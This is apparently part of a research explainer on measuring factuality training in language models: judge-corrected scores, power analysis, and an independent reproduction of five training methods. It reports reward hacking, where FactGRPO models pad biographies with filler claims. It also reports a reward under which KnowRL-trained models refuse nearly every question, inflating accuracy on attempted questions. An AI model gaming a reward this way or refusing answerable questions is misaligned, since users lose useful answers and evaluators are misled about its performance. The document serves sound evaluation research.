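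Using the same prompts before and after training reduces the number of answers needed, because a difficult subject then lowers both scores. If the scores of the two answers to each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs 28 prompts instead of 56. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number further. For the invented verifier, it would reduce the number of independent labels needed to compare the model before and after training by about 45%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes an R package for planning such studies.

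The published formulas mostly don't account for dependence between claims. Chaganty and colleagues admit in a footnote that their assumption of independent judgements "isn't quite true in practice", and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* lists dependent inputs among the cases it does not address. A simple remedy is to treat each answer as one item, score it by its precision, and let n and N count answers instead of claims.

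### Reporting the corrected score

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on makeshift fixes such as combining several prompts. An ordinary confidence interval around the raw score makes the problem worse because it accounts for the number of items but not the judge's errors. For 5,000 claims with a reported share of 85%, the interval is about ±1 point, although the true share in the invented example is 77.8%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true value, while their own intervals did about 95% of the time.

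Their interval combines the uncertainty from the test set and the human labels. In one example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it took about 200 labels to make the whole interval narrower than 10 points. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of item, correct or incorrect, adds more to the uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* provides a checklist for published results. A paper should state whether its scores are raw or corrected, which method it used, how many human labels it collected, and whether it collected them for every model or only one. It should give sensitivity, specificity and J for every model, with intervals, and state which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. If it compares models, it should also report the difference in J between them.

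Two models with the same J can have different error rates, so it is worth comparing specificity directly for a factuality-trained model. When both models answer the same prompts, the interval for the gain should come from resampling whole prompts, keeping each pair of answers and all their claims together. If J is low or differs clearly between the models, the checklist advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

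## An independent reproduction of five training methods, 2026

Most published gains from factuality training come from a single team's run, scored with the prompts, verifier and judge that team chose. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five factuality training methods. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then trained all five on one model and scored the results on shared benchmarks. No method reproduced in full. Only two improvements over the untrained model were significant on the shared benchmarks. One was the high precision of a model that gives one-word answers, and the other was a gain of 0.017 in one version of F1@K.

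### What the five methods reward

- *FLAME* uses DPO with the answer that has the larger share of supported claims as the preferred one, but only for requests that call for facts.
- Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, label an answer desirable if its F1@100 exceeds a threshold, and a sentence desirable if the evidence supports every claim in it.
- Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, give 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, with partial credit for supported facts in the reasoning behind a wrong answer.
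- FactGRPO, as Amatya and colleagues call the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewards factual precision plus a bonus if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer.
- Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, reward a correct short answer and add or subtract up to 2 points according to an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers collected before each round of training. The other three use reinforcement learning on fresh answers.

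### Results in the original setups

The table compares published changes with those Amatya and colleagues measured, in percentage points. A "released" model is one the original team trained and made public.

| Model | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, retrained | Biography FActScore, lead over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3 | F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
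| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B | F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released | Accuracy on attempted questions | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO, retrained | Biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH, retrained | Precision gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME was still more factual than the standard model in the reproduction, but the claim that it preserves helpfulness did not hold. Its answers won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons with the standard model's, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Different reward models and a newer judge, used because the original ones were unavailable, may explain part of this drop. The source of FLAME's factuality lead also changed. In the original, supervised fine-tuning accounted for 4.8 of the 5.6 points, before DPO began. In the reproduction, that stage contributed only 0.7 points.

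Huang and Chen trained FactAlign on a mix of factuality data and general preference data, but Amatya and colleagues left out the general data when they retrained it. Without that data, Huang and Chen's own model scored 61.3, slightly below the 61.7 it started from. So although the retrained model looks like the clearest failure in the reproduction, its result mostly confirms that FactAlign's gain depends on the mixture.

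Most of the original FactAlign gain also came from longer answers. Gemma-2B's claims per answer rose from 67 to 135, while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. At the original length, the higher precision would have added about 2 points of the 25-point gain.

### One model and shared benchmarks

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They used VeriScore to score answers to 495 requests for biographies and to the 253 other factual requests in Alpaca-Fact. They also tested short answers on TruthfulQA and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. GPT-4o graded these answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

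The "relevant" columns in the table come from a second scoring in which a language model filtered out claims that did not address the request. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model on biographies.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant | F1@20, relevant | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
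| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.424 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 0.435 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281* | 0.237* | 0.291* | 0.403 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342* | 0.231 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372* | 0.036* | 0.170 |

Among the models that still write biographies, the only significant gain is FactGRPO's lead of 0.017 in relevance-filtered F1. On Alpaca-Fact, no method was significantly better than the untrained model on any measure.

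The large drops on TruthfulQA came from supervised fine-tuning, not from the rewards. Accuracy had already fallen to 0.236 for FactGRPO and 0.165 for FAITH before reinforcement learning began. The stage that used each method's reward generally had little effect. It changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.007 and long-answer scores by less than 3 points, and none of these changes was significant.

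### Filler, brevity and refusals

FactGRPO's reward gives models credit for filler claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The factual part of its reward was 0.93. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 would get 12/21, or 0.57, and the 0.1 bonus for winning the relevance comparison would not make up the difference.

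Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and show that the reward rises with the number of filler claims. But their counts do not show that training made filler more common. They found filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the models that answer at length. Subtracting relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives 1.1 filler claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the figures are 4.4 and 4.0. The reward is flawed, but this short run is weak evidence that the model learned to exploit the flaw.

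FAITH gets the highest precision by producing very short biographies. They average three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model, and contain an average of 0.4 supported claims. The reward can encourage brevity because it accepts part of the correct answer. But the answers were already three words long after supervised fine-tuning on short answers, so the model more likely learned brevity by imitating those examples.

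The FAITH model also never refused, although the method is meant to encourage refusals when the model lacks knowledge. The formula that Dong and colleagues give suggests a reason. The points for the model's knowledge depend only on the question, so the model gets the same amount for a refusal as for a wrong guess and gains nothing by refusing.

KnowRL has the opposite problem. Its published accuracy on SimpleQA covers only the questions a model attempted, so it can rise even when the model gets fewer questions right. On 500 questions, the starting model refused 10% and got 9 of the other 449 right, or 2.0%. The released KnowRL model refused 93% and got 2 of the other 35 right, or 5.7%.

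The reward makes this behaviour worthwhile. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, attempting the question earns an average of

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Refusing earns 1, so it is the better choice whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, refusals rose to between 97% and 100% by the end of training. In a fifth run, which used both the paper's learning rate and its initial supervised stage, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

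The April 2026 version of the KnowRL paper reports that one model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% of SimpleQA questions before training to 57.7% after, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered about 1.7% of the questions correctly both times, so the reported rise in accuracy on attempted questions, from 2.1% to 2.8%, came entirely from refusing more. A refusal is still better for the reader than a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues also found that penalizing refusals eventually led the model to guess.

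### Choices that move the scores

Amatya and colleagues changed one part of the evaluation at a time and rescored the same answers. Most changes had an effect far larger than 0.017.

| Choice | Change tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Filter out irrelevant claims | Precision 4 to 7 points lower on biographies, 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Evidence source | Wikipedia article instead of web search | Untrained model's biography precision falls from 0.351 to 0.140 |
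| K | 29 instead of 5 | Untrained model's biography F1@K falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Empty answers | Leave them out instead of scoring them 0 | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 0.101 to 0.781 |
| Judge | gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o | Untrained model's TruthfulQA accuracy rises from 0.416 to 0.466 |

Changing K mostly shifts every model's score by the same amount, which makes papers hard to compare but leaves the ranking intact. However, whether FactGRPO's gain was significant depended on K. The researchers had set K at 20, the median number of claims in an earlier pool of models. Adding the final FactGRPO model to the pool raises the median to 23, and at that value the gain of 0.017 is no longer significant.

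The evidence source changed the ranking. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly below the untrained model's with web search, but significantly above it with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and FactGRPO may have made relatively more of the kind of claims an encyclopedia records. The finding that no method raised precision among the models that answer at length therefore holds only for web search.

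How empty answers are scored matters mainly for FAITH, because most of its Alpaca-Fact answers contain no checkable claim. Counting these answers as 0 gives FAITH one of the worst scores in the comparison, and leaving them out gives it the best. Neither score is very useful unless the number of claims is reported with it.

Changing the judge altered up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. The large drops for FactGRPO and FAITH remained, but FactAlign's lead over the untrained model shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3. Scores also vary between repeated runs. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims for fewer than half of them.

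### The human audit

Amatya and colleagues drew the 300 claims in their audit evenly from the six models. They balanced the sample between claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and between claims that the relevance filter had kept and removed. The two authors who labelled the claims did not see the automatic labels but could read the original sentence and up to ten search results for each claim.

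VeriScore agreed with one author on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, about as often as the two authors agreed with each other (78%). It matched their consensus more often (84%), but the consensus leaves out every claim on which they disagreed, and those are probably the hardest. The higher figure therefore does not show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

If VeriScore were right about 97% of all the claims it accepts and 65% of those it rejects, as in the audit, a precision P would correspond to a true supported share of

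0.97 P + 0.35 (1 − P) = 0.35 + 0.62 P

The untrained model's biography score of 0.351 would become about 0.57. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from a specially balanced sample and from claims that two people found clear enough to agree on.

The relevance filter was also too strict. The authors, by consensus, agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The true amount of filler is therefore probably lower than the counts above, and filler probably explains less of the loss of precision.

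### Agreement on claims and gains from training

VeriScore agrees with people about as well as two people agree with each other, but the benchmark cannot reliably detect a small gain from training, partly because VeriScore's errors are large compared with the gain. The two rates from the audit, applied to a score of 0.351, imply that 57% of claims are supported and that VeriScore accepts 60% of these and rejects 98% of unsupported claims. If training changed a model's wording so that VeriScore accepted 63% of its supported claims, the score would rise by 0.03 × 0.57, or 0.017, even though the answers contained no more supported claims than before.

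The audit is too small to detect such a shift. It includes about 25 rejected claims per model, so even if the authors had agreed on every one, the margin would be about ±12 points for the estimate of a model's true supported share and about ±17 points for the difference between two models.

The audit also does not show whether VeriScore exaggerates or understates a gain. If training leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, a real gain of 10 points raises the score by about 5.8 points. If training instead leaves the 97% and 65% unchanged, a 10-point rise in the score reflects a real gain of 6.2 points. Researchers would have to label more claims from each model, before and after training, to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

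Even perfect agreement would not show whether the answers had improved, because it covers only whether the search results support them, not relevance, refusals or missing facts.

### Limits of the reproduction

The shared comparison was a harder test for some methods than their original tests, because Amatya and colleagues trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to each model. Ren and colleagues had also used adapters, as had Dong and colleagues, so this difference matters mainly for the other three methods.

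FLAME was also at a disadvantage because it is meant to train a model on its own answers, but in the shared comparison Llama-3.1-8B learned partly from answers by Llama-2-70B. The original experiments suggest that this reduces factuality. *FLAME* reports that a model fine-tuned on its own biographies had a FActScore of 37.9, compared with 35.7 when it was fine-tuned on more accurate biographies written with the help of a search tool.

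The long-answer tests were also a poor match for FAITH. Amatya and colleagues included them because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method, but their paper defines the task as giving short answers to factual questions.

The reproduction trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original's roughly 3,700. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. FLAME's reward was slightly lower for the trained model's answers than for the untrained model's. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how accuracy changes when training does raise a factuality score.

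The shortened training does not fully explain the smaller gains. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, supervised fine-tuning alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the reproduction, the same stage raised it only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The untrained model was nominally the same in both studies, so the 9-point difference in starting precision must come from the prompts, the evidence or the scoring. Some of the published gain may also depend on these factors.

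Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about discrepancies between their papers and the code or models they had released. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. It supplied missing training data for the last stage of its method and confirmed that it had lost one of the configuration files.

The study found no substantial gains, but it did not prove that the methods cannot produce them. With about 490 biographies per model, a difference of 0.017 was statistically significant, so gains of the published size would have been obvious. However, the significance tests account only for the choice of prompts, and the researchers trained most methods only once. They trained FactGRPO twice, first without the relevance bonus and then with it, and the relevance-filtered F1 scores were 0.357 and 0.343. Both were above the untrained model's 0.325, which is mild evidence of a real improvement,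 but the two runs differed by 0.014, nearly as much as the smaller gain of 0.018.
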